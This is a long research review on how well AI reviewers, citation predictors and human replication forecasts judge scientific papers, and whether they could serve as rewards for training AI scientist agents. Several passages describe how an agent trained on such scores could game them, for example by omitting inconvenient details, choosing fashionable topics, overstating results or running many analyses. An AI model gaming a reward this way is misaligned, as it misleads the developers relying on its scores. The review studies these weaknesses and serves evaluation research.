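A detector classified 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as written by AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) compared human and AI reviews on the 8,015 papers that had at least one of each. The average human score predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI score. The area chairs had these reviews when they made their decisions, so neither figure measures forecasting alone.

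Models that had no part in the decisions predicted them about as well as the AI reviews did. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 504 ICLR 2026 papers and predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.71. Its scores were nevertheless closer to the average human score than a held-out human reviewer's were, at 0.882 compared with 0.835 on a measure where 1 means identical scores.

Two automated reviewers can be equally close to the average human scores but differ in how well they rank papers. Suppose human reviewers give two papers average scores of 3 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. An automated reviewer that gives both papers a 5 misses each average by two points, so its alignment is 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. Another that gives them 1 and 9 has the same alignment, but only this one ranks the papers correctly. The first would be useless as a reward because it gives both papers the same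 score.

Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding human reviewers. In a simulation on 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. At a correlation of 0.49, averaging five scores reduces variance only as much as averaging 1.7 independent scores. Five reviews from a single model, as in The AI Scientist, might be even more correlated.

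Guo tested newer models on ICLR 2027 submissions before the conference had made its decisions. Each model estimated a paper's percentile among all submissions, and Guo compared this with the average rating from two human reviewers. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rank correlation was 0.44 on 99 papers, against 0.23 for a third reviewer on the same papers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32 on 119 papers, against 0.14 for the third reviewer. The samples were small, and the 95% intervals for the difference between each model and the third reviewer just include zero. Some of the human reviewers may also have used AI, which would make the models look better.

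The same models did much worse when they used the official four-point scale. Across 475 reviews by 20 models, all but two ratings were a 2 or a 3, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. On a set of at most 40 ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51 when Guo used their ratings, but 0.66 and 0.72 when he used their percentiles. Gemini 4 Argon's AUC was 0.84 with ratings and 0.92 with percentiles. The 0.92 exceeds the estimated ceiling of 0.88, probably because the set was small and included many clear cases, such as papers chosen for talks and papers with very low scores.

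These ties would be a serious problem for training with GRPO. If all eight papers in a group receive a 2, the agent learns nothing from them. A percentile or a probability of acceptance would preserve more of the ranking.

Memory can also inflate results on old papers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct first author for 27 ICLR 2026 papers when given only their titles. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in 11 of its reviews that it recognised the paper, and it accepted all 11, including three that ICLR had rejected and one that the authors had withdrawn. Memory won't help a predictor judge a paper that an agent has just written. To rule memory out, Guo registered tests on up to 1,000 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, and the conference will announce its decisions on 16 December 2026.

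### When the reviewer model changes

An automated reviewer's standards can change greatly between model versions. Guo gave 183 random ICLR 2027 submissions to two versions of Claude Opus released seven months apart. Version 4.6 rated 62% of them 3 or 4, which counts as acceptance, while version 5.5 did so for 10%. Version 5.5 rejected 95 papers that version 4.6 had accepted and accepted none that version 4.6 had rejected. Two Gemini models differed by about as much, accepting 68% and 15% of 60 submissions.

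Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help. On a smaller set of papers, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6's rose to 92%. Much of the change between versions came from the written criticism. When Guo removed all scores from the reviews and had both versions rate the same texts, the newer version's reviews led to an acceptance rate 35 percentage points lower than the older version's.

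Rankings were more stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two versions' percentiles on 57 papers. A developer who replaced the reviewer during training would therefore keep much of the ranking, and a uniform shift in scores would not affect GRPO. But the developer could no longer compare average rewards from before and after the change, or use the same cut-off to decide which papers to submit. Comparisons of AI scientist agents scored by different reviewers have the same problem.

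Models from different companies also use the scale differently. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave higher scores to accepted ICLR papers than to rejected ones. But the Google model's median score for rejected papers was 6, the same as the human reviewers' median for accepted papers.

### Which qualities the scores capture

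An automated reviewer could predict decisions by judging a paper's correctness, writing or importance. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) scored these qualities separately for finance papers. It used GPT-4o to rate 276 papers from 2024 conferences, held after the model's training data ended, on originality, significance, correctness, exposition and overall quality. The outcome was publication in one of the three leading finance journals within two years, which 6.5% of the papers achieved.

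Papers with an overall score one standard deviation higher were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be published, even after adjustment for the authors' reputations. The scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but those for originality and significance did not. Giving the model a referee guide with instructions to focus on importance did not change this, and GPT-5's scores showed the same pattern.

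These results suggest that an agent rewarded by such a score would learn to write sound, clear papers but get little useful guidance on which questions to study. Journal editors may judge importance imperfectly, but they decide the outcome this predictor has to forecast.

### Useful reviews and accurate forecasts

A review can help authors without predicting the decision on their paper. The best recent results for AI reviewers concern this kind of usefulness.

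*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI and human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before submission. Authors rated the experts' reviews highly, and former journal editors called them some of the best they had seen. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers in two versions. One used the experts' instructions and no additional tools, and the other used its own instructions and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, and former editors judged a sample of them.

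The AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion. They contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This is strong evidence that current models can give authors better comments than well-paid experts do. But rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal, so the experiment did not test predictions of acceptance. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the comments led to better papers.

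*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest deployment of AI reviewers so far. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper. By design, it gave no scores or recommendations.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues and making technical errors. The most frequent complaint in written comments was poor assessment of novelty and significance, which fits the results on finance papers. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

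### Finding planted errors

Researchers can test an automated reviewer without relying on human opinion by planting errors in papers, because they then know what is wrong with each one. Biswas and colleagues made 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's AAAI conference, each with one flaw. The AAAI-26 system found 64% of the flaws, while a single prompt to the same model found 43%. The system caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of the flaws concerning a paper's significance.

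*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI review systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Each of the seven errors that every system missed was made by deleting information from the paper. This gap is worrying if an agent trains on review scores, because leaving out an inconvenient detail is easier than fixing the problem behind it. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the best system may also have reported many errors that were not there.

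Models can also find the same error but give it different weight. In Guo's study, four models flagged the same discrepancy between an award-winning paper's abstract and a later section, but rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2. This matters because a training reward has to turn criticism into a number.

### Reviewers trained by reinforcement learning

Developers can also train a model specifically to review papers. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained a small model with 8 billion parameters to investigate a paper step by step. At each step, the model reads a section or looks up a table or equation, then records claims, open questions and findings in a log. The final review must cite log entries for every strength and weakness it lists.

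The model first learned to imitate a much larger one and then trained with GRPO on ICLR 2025 papers. Its reward combined four components:

- a penalty for invalid steps, such as citing a log entry that does not exist
- a score for completeness, which requires a summary, a strength, a weakness and an overall score
- another model's rating of the review's technical depth and use of specific evidence
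- the closeness of its overall score to the human average.

On 1,000 papers from ICLR 2026, ProReviewer had the highest average quality score of the methods compared, including ones that used a 397-billion-parameter model. Human evaluators preferred its reviews on three of four criteria. However, it found only 27% of planted logical errors, against 21% for the next best method. None of the four components of its reward directly rewards finding a real error, and the last one, like all alignment scores, lets a reviewer do fairly well by staying near the average.

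Other specialised reviewers have done far worse at finding errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. Two open reviewers tuned for machine learning caught at most 2.8% of the errors in either field. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, caught 73.3% of those in the machine-learning papers. Such a specialised reviewer might still predict human scores well, but an agent trained on its scores would get almost no reward for avoiding errors.

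Automated reviewers have also given good scores to unsound papers, partly because a finished paper may not show how its results were obtained. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which audits looked for hidden methodological failures in AI-written research. The audits' accuracy was 53.7% with only the manuscript, barely better than guessing on a balanced set of cases, and 81.5% with records of the research process. Conference reviewers rarely see such records, but the developer of an AI scientist agent can save every experiment the agent runs and give the full record to the predictor.

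## Predicting citations from a paper's text

Citation counts exist for millions of papers, so a citation predictor can learn from far more examples than a predictor of conference decisions. The counts also show whether other researchers used the work, which reviewers struggle to predict.

### Scientific Judge

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) trained a family of open language models, called Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited of two papers using only their titles, abstracts and publication dates. The training pairs came from 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024. The two papers in each pair had the same subcategory and about the same date, and the more cited one led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics and 10% in computer science.

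Training used GRPO. For each pair, the model wrote eight answers, each with reasoning and a final choice. A correct choice received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. This was an observed-outcome reward because the citations already existed. Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to supply a predicted-outcome reward for new ideas.

In the tests, each model judged every pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and scored only if it was right both times. Flipping a coin would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 5.3% to 61.9%, so part of its gain came from learning to ignore the order. The 30-billion-parameter model started much higher:

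| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. The difference is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 scored higher in computer science (87.5% to 83.5%), while Scientific Judge scored higher in physics, the field that dominated its training. For an agent that writes machine-learning papers, a strong general model may therefore predict citations as well as a specialised one, although a smaller judge would be cheaper to run thousands of times.

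Training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs of papers published after the underlying model's release, so memory of the papers does not explain the gain.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether the judge had merely learned to recognise well-known groups and fashionable subjects. They built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subcategory and quarter. Another 245 pairs matched papers with similar titles and abstracts. Training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across both tests and two model sizes, so the judge had learned something beyond the author's name and the broad topic.

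The judge still uses fame when the text reveals it. In one published example, it correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would receive more citations than a paper on extracting structured information. Its written reasoning referred to Google's "brand power". Using fame is a sensible way to forecast citations, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between two ideas.

### Wide gaps and close calls

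The main test had stricter requirements than the training data. The more-cited paper had to lead by at least 32 citations and by at least half of its own count. A pair with 60 and 20 citations qualifies, but one with 60 and 40 does not. This filter is reasonable because a lead of 12 citations to 10 may be luck and would add noise to the labels, but it also removes the hardest comparisons.

The normal model from the best-of-*n* calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a predictor's scores have a correlation *r* with the logarithm of citations. For two papers whose log citations differ by *g* standard deviations, the chance of ranking them correctly is

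Φ(*rg* / √(2(1 − *r*²)))

With *r* = 0.5, the same predictor gives very different accuracies:

| Gap between the papers (standard deviations) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 89% |
| Random pairs | 67% |

A model could be 82.7% accurate on pairs with wide citation gaps and still be much less accurate on random pairs and close to guessing on pairs with small gaps. However, Scientific Judge's scores are lower than ordinary accuracy would be, because the model must be right in both orders of the two papers.

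*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs et al., 2025) describes no minimum citation gap between the papers it compares. Its predictor, a small network that takes a numerical summary of the title and abstract, chose the more-cited of two papers 66.5% of the time in computational linguistics and 64.8% of the time for ICLR papers. These figures are lower than Scientific Judge's partly because the predictor was much simpler and had less training data, so Scientific Judge's citation-gap filter accounts for only some of the difference.

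The ICLR test in the first table used an even stronger filter. Tong and colleagues removed papers with unsure or divided reviewers, then kept only the top and bottom 10% by average rating. The median difference within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, and one pair had ratings of 10 and 0. The 88.5% result is therefore not comparable with the AUCs of about 0.7 for automated reviewers, which had to rank all accepted papers against all rejected ones. Hoepner and colleagues did not use such a filter, and their predictor of ICLR review scores was right on only 59.4% of pairs.

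Comparisons between similar papers matter most in training, because an agent's attempts at the same task will usually be more alike than a paper with 60 citations and one with 20.

### Five levels of impact

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a predictor that scores each idea separately. A language model extracted a research goal and a description of the main idea from each of about 50,000 computer science papers published between 2010 and 2024, leaving out the results. Each paper's label came from its citations per year:

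| Level | Citations per year |
|---|---|
| Very low | up to 0.32 |
| Low | above 0.32, below 5 |
| Medium | 5 to below 15 |
| High | 15 to below 40 |
| Very high | 40 or more |

An 8-billion-parameter model learned to predict the level from the goal and the idea. On 7,496 unseen papers, it chose the exact level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without training. Always choosing the same level would score at most 20.7%. The model was within one level for 90.6% of papers, although always answering "medium" would achieve 62%. Its rank correlation with the true levels was 0.756, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.

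These are good results for a predictor that isn't given a paper's findings, but the choice of test papers made the task easier. Kale and colleagues selected papers so that the five levels were almost equally common. In an ordinary sample, few computer science papers receive 40 citations a year, so the predictor would mostly be ranking papers with similar, low counts.

Dividing citations by a paper's age also doesn't correct for differences between fields. A routine paper on language models can collect more citations per year than an excellent one on formal verification because more people write about language models. Part of the predictor's correlation may therefore come from recognising popular subjects.

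The possible size of this effect is easy to work out if we treat 0.756 as an ordinary correlation. Suppose topic accounts for 30% of the variance in the labels. A predictor that recognised nothing but the topic would reach a correlation of √0.3, or 0.55, and would be useless for comparing ideas on one topic. If the actual predictor captured all of the topic effect, its correlation within a topic would be

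√((0.756² − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3)) = 0.62

If topic accounted for half the variance, the within-topic correlation would be only 0.38. The true share is unknown.

Kale and colleagues criticise Scientific Judge for comparing papers with different goals, which they say makes it sensitive to cues such as topic popularity. Their own data only partly avoid this problem, because each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the data rarely, if ever, contain two ideas for the same goal with different labels. The predictor could therefore learn to score the goal and largely ignore the idea. This would matter for an agent trained on its score, which would be given the goal and could change only the idea. Predicting from the goals alone would show how serious the problem is. Scientific Judge's pairs, matched by subcategory and date, protect better against it, although a subcategory such as computational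 linguistics still contains both crowded and neglected topics.

### Forecasting citations for new AI papers

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025. Predictors are trained on the first year's papers and tested on the second year's, using only information available when each paper appeared. One task is to forecast how many citations a paper will receive in its first 12 months.

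| Information given to the predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.46 |
| Citation and publication records of the authors and references | 0.37 |
| Title, abstract, and text of references and authors' earlier papers | 0.50 |
| All of the above | 0.51 |

An AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing its own predictors reached 0.53. Its average error was 4.3 citations, and the average paper received about 5.8.

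The correlation near 0.5 that Ajith and colleagues found is probably a more realistic guide to forecasts for new AI papers than 0.756, because they did not balance their sample by citation count. But first-year citations are noisy, and most of the predictors they tested were simple statistical models, so a large language model trained on the same data might do better. Hoepner and colleagues also reached a correlation of about 0.5 on computational linguistics papers, and found that using the full text improved predictions little over using the title and abstract alone.

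The abstract is informative partly because it contains results. Hoepner and colleagues found that phrases such as "sub to superhuman performance" raised their ICLR predictor's forecasts. When they gave predictors only the research hypothesis, pairwise accuracy on computational linguistics papers fell from 66.5% to 61.5%, and the important phrases were names of methods and topics. A forecast made before the experiment therefore uses less information, while one made from the finished abstract depends on claims the agent wrote itself.

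Topic popularity is also partly predictable. In PreScience, the citations a topic's earlier papers had received correlated at 0.61 with the change in the topic's share of papers the following year. An agent could get a high citation forecast by choosing growing topics, whether or not its ideas were good.

Another PreScience task is to predict the content of a future paper from the earlier work that most influenced it. A language model rated the similarity between the predicted and actual abstracts from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.6, and 5.9 when it could search the earlier literature. Using one of the influential papers as the prediction scored 4.3. Ajith and colleagues then had GPT-5 generate a year of imaginary papers, adding each day's output to the literature available for the next. The generated papers were less diverse than real papers from the same period and became increasingly similar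 to earlier generated ones. A predictor that scores each paper separately would not detect this repetition.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

An unpublished idea has no citations, so researchers need another way to test forecasts of its impact. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) looked for later papers that resembled the idea. The open model Llama 3.3 generated 200 AI research ideas using only papers from before June 2023. For half the ideas, it read a paper and searched for related work, and for the other half it received only a topic name. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months.

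An idea's score was the highest score among the later papers that closely resembled it, or zero if there were none. Each paper's score was

0.6 × citations + 0.4 × top venue

with citations rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the collection and "top venue" equal to 1 for papers at seven leading conferences.

The ideas based on a literature search averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119, a ratio of 2.5. When another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated the same ideas from 1 to 10, the two groups had almost the same average for overall quality, 7.44 and 7.40. The ideas without a search got higher ratings for both novelty and expected impact. Among the 100 ideas based on a search, the later score had a rank correlation of −0.29 with judged novelty, −0.23 with judged impact and +0.25 with judged feasibility.

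An unusual idea has fewer similar papers in any collection, so the scoring method itself penalises novelty. This makes the negative correlation with novelty less alarming. Jiang acknowledges this conformity bias, and also that a good idea might score zero because nobody pursued it in time.

Most of the 2.5-fold gap also comes from whether an idea matched any later paper. With a search, 81% of ideas matched at least one, compared with 42% without a search. Among ideas that matched, the average score was about 0.37 with a search and 0.28 without, a ratio of only 1.3. The median score with a search was 0.403, the score for an idea that resembles a top-venue paper with a tiny fraction of the highest citation count. The score therefore mostly measures whether an idea resembles some paper at a leading conference.

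Llama 3.3's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cut-off, so the model may have seen some of the "future" papers. But both sets of ideas came from the same model, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference between them.

HindSight gives good reason to distrust ratings of novelty and impact as forecasts, but it tested only one judge model, and a fairly small one. Language models do better when asked directly about citations to real papers. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 81.6% on wide-gap pairs. GPT-5's correlation of 0.40 on the ideas Kale and colleagues extracted falls between these two results. However, those ideas all came from published papers, and an agent's proposals may include many that would never have worked.

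### What citations measure

Citations partly measure reputation, so even a perfect citation forecast would partly reward it. Papers by well-known authors attract more citations, and papers with many citations attract still more, which sociologists call cumulative advantage. Ajith and colleagues connect this to their finding that records of authors and references alone gave a correlation of 0.37. Two equally good papers can also end up with different citation counts because one happened to get more citations early on. The noise ceiling for citations is hard to estimate because nobody can publish the same paper separately to two audiences, the way the NeurIPS experiment gave the same papers to two committees.

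Citations correlate only weakly with review scores. Among 15,002 accepted papers with at least one citation, Hoepner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.193 between the average review score and the logarithm of citations per month. For NeurIPS papers, the correlation was about 0.1 or lower. Cortes and Lawrence likewise found a near-zero correlation among papers accepted in 2014. Developers who switch from predicted reviews to predicted citations are therefore giving the agent a different goal.

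Slow recognition causes a smaller error on average, because it is as rare in psychology as in computer science. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that very few psychology articles become highly cited after the usual counting periods. A predictor trained on early counts would still underrate those few articles, and Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation of Scientific Judge.

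A high citation count also does not show that a finding is correct. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) studied 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. Papers that experts had expected to fail also received more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but their data cannot establish the cause.

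The blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) pointed out that the press release turned "153 more" into "153 times more". In the same post, Carol Ting raised the more serious objection that a single replication with a p-value above 0.05 does not show that the original finding was false. A commenter suggested that replication projects might choose famous, doubtful papers, which alone could create the pattern. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had tried to avoid this by using only projects with objective selection rules.

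Other datasets do not show the same citation advantage for unreliable papers. *Revised* (2019) found no relation between replication and citation counts in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, one of the three projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy later combined. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* used 190 replication attempts, 80 of them successful, and concluded that citation counts were a weak and inconsistent predictor of research quality. In systems biology, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports about 30% more citations for reproducible models published between 2013 and 2020. Reproducing a computer model is a different test from repeating an experiment on new people, so this result need not conflict with those from psychology.

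Researchers also disagree about whether citations fall after a failed replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy saw no significant change, and *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* found little adjustment after 95 replications in psychology. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample of 228 failed replications and estimated an average decline of 14% over 14 years. Even if that estimate is right, the average paper keeps most of its citations after its main finding fails to replicate. A predictor trained on citation counts would learn to score such a paper almost as highly as if the finding had replicated.

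## Human forecasts of replication and the SCORE programme

Replicating a finding gives more direct evidence about it than counting its citations does, but replications are slow and expensive. Since 2012, researchers have tested whether people can predict how a replication will turn out.

### Betting on replications

Anna Dreber and colleagues ran prediction markets in 2012 and 2014 on studies that the Reproducibility Project: Psychology was about to repeat. Three later replication projects also had markets, and *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results of all four.

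Participants, mostly academics, first completed a survey estimating the probability that each finding would replicate. They then received tokens and traded contracts for about two weeks. A contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing otherwise. Someone who believed a finding had a 70% chance of replicating could expect to profit by buying the contract at 0.55 or selling it at 0.85. Such trades move the price towards the traders' shared opinion, so the final price can serve as a group forecast. In three of the projects, successful replication meant a significant effect (p < 0.05) in the original direction. Many Labs 2, which had much larger samples, required p < 0.0001.

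A forecast counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%:

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

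The overall difference between markets and surveys could be chance (p = 0.29). Market prices had a smaller average error than survey averages (0.384 against 0.423), partly because they were further from 50%. The correlation with outcomes was almost the same, 0.58 for markets and 0.56 for surveys. Most of the information was therefore already in the surveys, which are much easier to run.

Forecasters were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Of the 31 findings priced below 0.5, only three replicated, while 25 of the other 72 failed. Low prices therefore predicted failure much more reliably than high prices predicted success. Gordon and colleagues note that some failures may have been false negatives, because two projects had limited power to detect effects smaller than the original ones.

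Uniform optimism in the forecasts would not affect GRPO training, but it would mislead a developer who trusted every finding with a forecast above 50%, since about a third of those findings failed to replicate.

### How much the p-value explains

The original p-value also predicted replication. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with p ≤ 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher p-value. These rates imply groups of about 46 and 57 findings. A rule that predicted replication for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 75 times out of 103, the same as the markets.

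The blog post *Predicting Replication Outcomes* makes a similar comparison and concludes that simple statistical rules perform nearly as well as markets and are much easier to apply to thousands of papers. Market prices still correlated more strongly with outcomes than the two p-value categories (0.58 against 0.46). This suggests that traders knew something beyond the p-value, though part of the difference may arise because prices can express finer degrees of confidence than two categories can.

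A model trained to imitate human forecasts would probably also learn to rely on p-values, which an agent could exploit by running many analyses.

### Forecasts beyond the first four projects

The most recent test used older and more famous research. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast replications of classic studies in social psychology and decision-making. The original papers had a median of 1,039 citations. Each trader received $50 to bet with, and final payments depended on the replication results.

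Market prices implied a replication rate of 70% and the survey implied 65%, but 16 of the 28 findings (57%) replicated. Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43 and survey answers at 0.26. Each method predicted 18 outcomes correctly, only two more than predicting success every time. The markets' Brier score was 0.22, while giving every finding a 57% chance would have scored 0.245.

These figures are uncertain because they are based on so few findings. The 95% interval for the markets' correlation is 0.07 to 0.69, and the correlation was 0.08 in the first round of trading and 0.56 in the second. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports a correlation of 0.48 between survey forecasts and outcomes for 26 replications, also below the pooled figure from the first four projects.

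People have done worse on less familiar questions. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study in which both markets and surveys were right on only 50% of 22 tests, which applied established theories in new settings instead of repeating earlier experiments. In another study, cancer researchers forecast the results of five replications of experiments in mice. None succeeded, and the researchers' forecasts of statistical significance were right only 30% of the time. An agent's new ideas may be more like these cases than like a direct repeat of a published psychology experiment.

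### How SCORE worked

The early projects covered about a hundred findings in total, and SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) applied the same idea to thousands. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research funder, paid for the programme. In *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust* (2026), Brian Nosek, one of the programme's leaders, told the Association for Psychological Science that the goal was to find out whether automated indicators of research credibility were possible.

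*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) describes the programme's three main steps. First, researchers extracted claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. Next, two teams collected human forecasts of whether the claims would replicate, while three others built automated predictors. Finally, independent researchers tested a small share of the claims with new data to check the forecasts.

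One human team, Replication Markets, forecast about 3,000 claims. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan for monthly rounds of about 300 claims from mid-2019 to mid-2020. Participants first completed surveys on their own and then traded in a market. The organisers set each market's opening price with a simple decision tree that was about 70% accurate.

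The other team, repliCATS, used a structured group discussion method called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each person in a small group read a claim and privately gave the lowest and highest plausible probabilities that it would replicate, along with a best estimate. The group then saw and discussed everyone's estimates and reasons, and each person privately estimated all three values again. A formula combined these into one forecast. *repliCATS-SCORE* describes the resulting dataset, which covers 4,000 claims and includes 38 ways of combining the estimates.

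Both methods are far too slow to reward an agent directly. A hundred training steps like DeepSeek-R1's produce 51,200 outputs, which would take 14 years to score at 300 claims a month. Human forecasts are more useful for training or evaluating an automated predictor.

The replication outcomes took even longer. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021), a doctoral thesis on the forecasts, does not include their accuracy because COVID-19 restrictions delayed the replications. The programme published its main results in April 2026, more than six years after the first forecasts.

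### How accurate the SCORE forecasts were

Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, compared both teams' forecasts with 37 independent, high-powered replications. Accuracy depended on how the researchers combined the individual answers, so they reported a median and a range for each team:

| Team | AUC | Share correct |
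|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) |

The two teams reached the same median AUC with very different methods, and both results are in line with earlier forecasting studies.

The ranges in the table do not include the uncertainty from testing only 37 claims. If about half of them replicated, the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.76 would run from roughly 0.60 to 0.92. The medians of 73% and 68% correspond to 27 and 25 correct forecasts, a difference of two claims between the teams. The data are also insufficient to tell whether the trading improved on the decision tree's 70% accuracy.

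The Center for Open Science press release gives higher success rates, 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, each on the method's "best performing metric". These figures match the highest accuracies that Mody and colleagues report for the two methods, but the press release seems to have swapped the teams. Mody and colleagues give 76% for Replication Markets and 78% for repliCATS.

The medians are a better guide to future accuracy than the best formula's 78%, because choosing the best of many formulas after seeing the outcomes tends to overstate its accuracy (the winner's curse). The best formula's lead is also small, with 29 correct forecasts, four more than the repliCATS median.

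### A test on COVID-19 preprints

SCORE also ran a smaller study on preprints about the social and behavioural side of the pandemic. The two teams forecast whether 100 claims would replicate, and other researchers completed 29 high-powered replications, of which 19 succeeded. Always predicting success would therefore have been 66% accurate.

Marcoci and colleagues report that the markets' opening prices, which came from the original p-values, were right for 76% of the claims. The final prices, after trading, were right for 69%, and the average survey answer was right for 72%. The drop from opening to final prices is only two claims, which is too few to show that trading reduced accuracy, but there is no sign that trading improved it.

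The repliCATS team compared experienced participants, mostly graduate students and researchers, with undergraduates. Before discussion, experienced groups classified 69% of claims correctly and undergraduate groups 59%. After discussion, the figures were 64% for experienced groups and 66% for undergraduate groups. Experience in judging research gave no clear advantage, although few participants were experts on the specific topics. Measures such as knowledge of statistics or experience with preregistration also did not reliably predict who would forecast well.

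This makes it hard for a developer to know whose forecasts to use to train a predictor. The study gives little reason to expect better forecasts from a panel of qualified researchers, at least for fast-moving research outside their own field.

### What the replications found

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports the full set of replications, which tested 274 claims from 164 papers. The new result was significant and in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims and 49.3% of the papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

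Some decline is normal even in honest research, because the project selected only positive results, and these are more likely to have benefited from luck. But the drop also makes the outcome harder to forecast. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. For a correlation of 0.25, that takes about 330 people. If the true correlation is only 0.10, a study of 330 people finds a significant effect in the right direction about 44% of the time, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect exactly would be right only 56% of the time. Larger replications would reduce this noise and raise the highest accuracy any predictor could reach.

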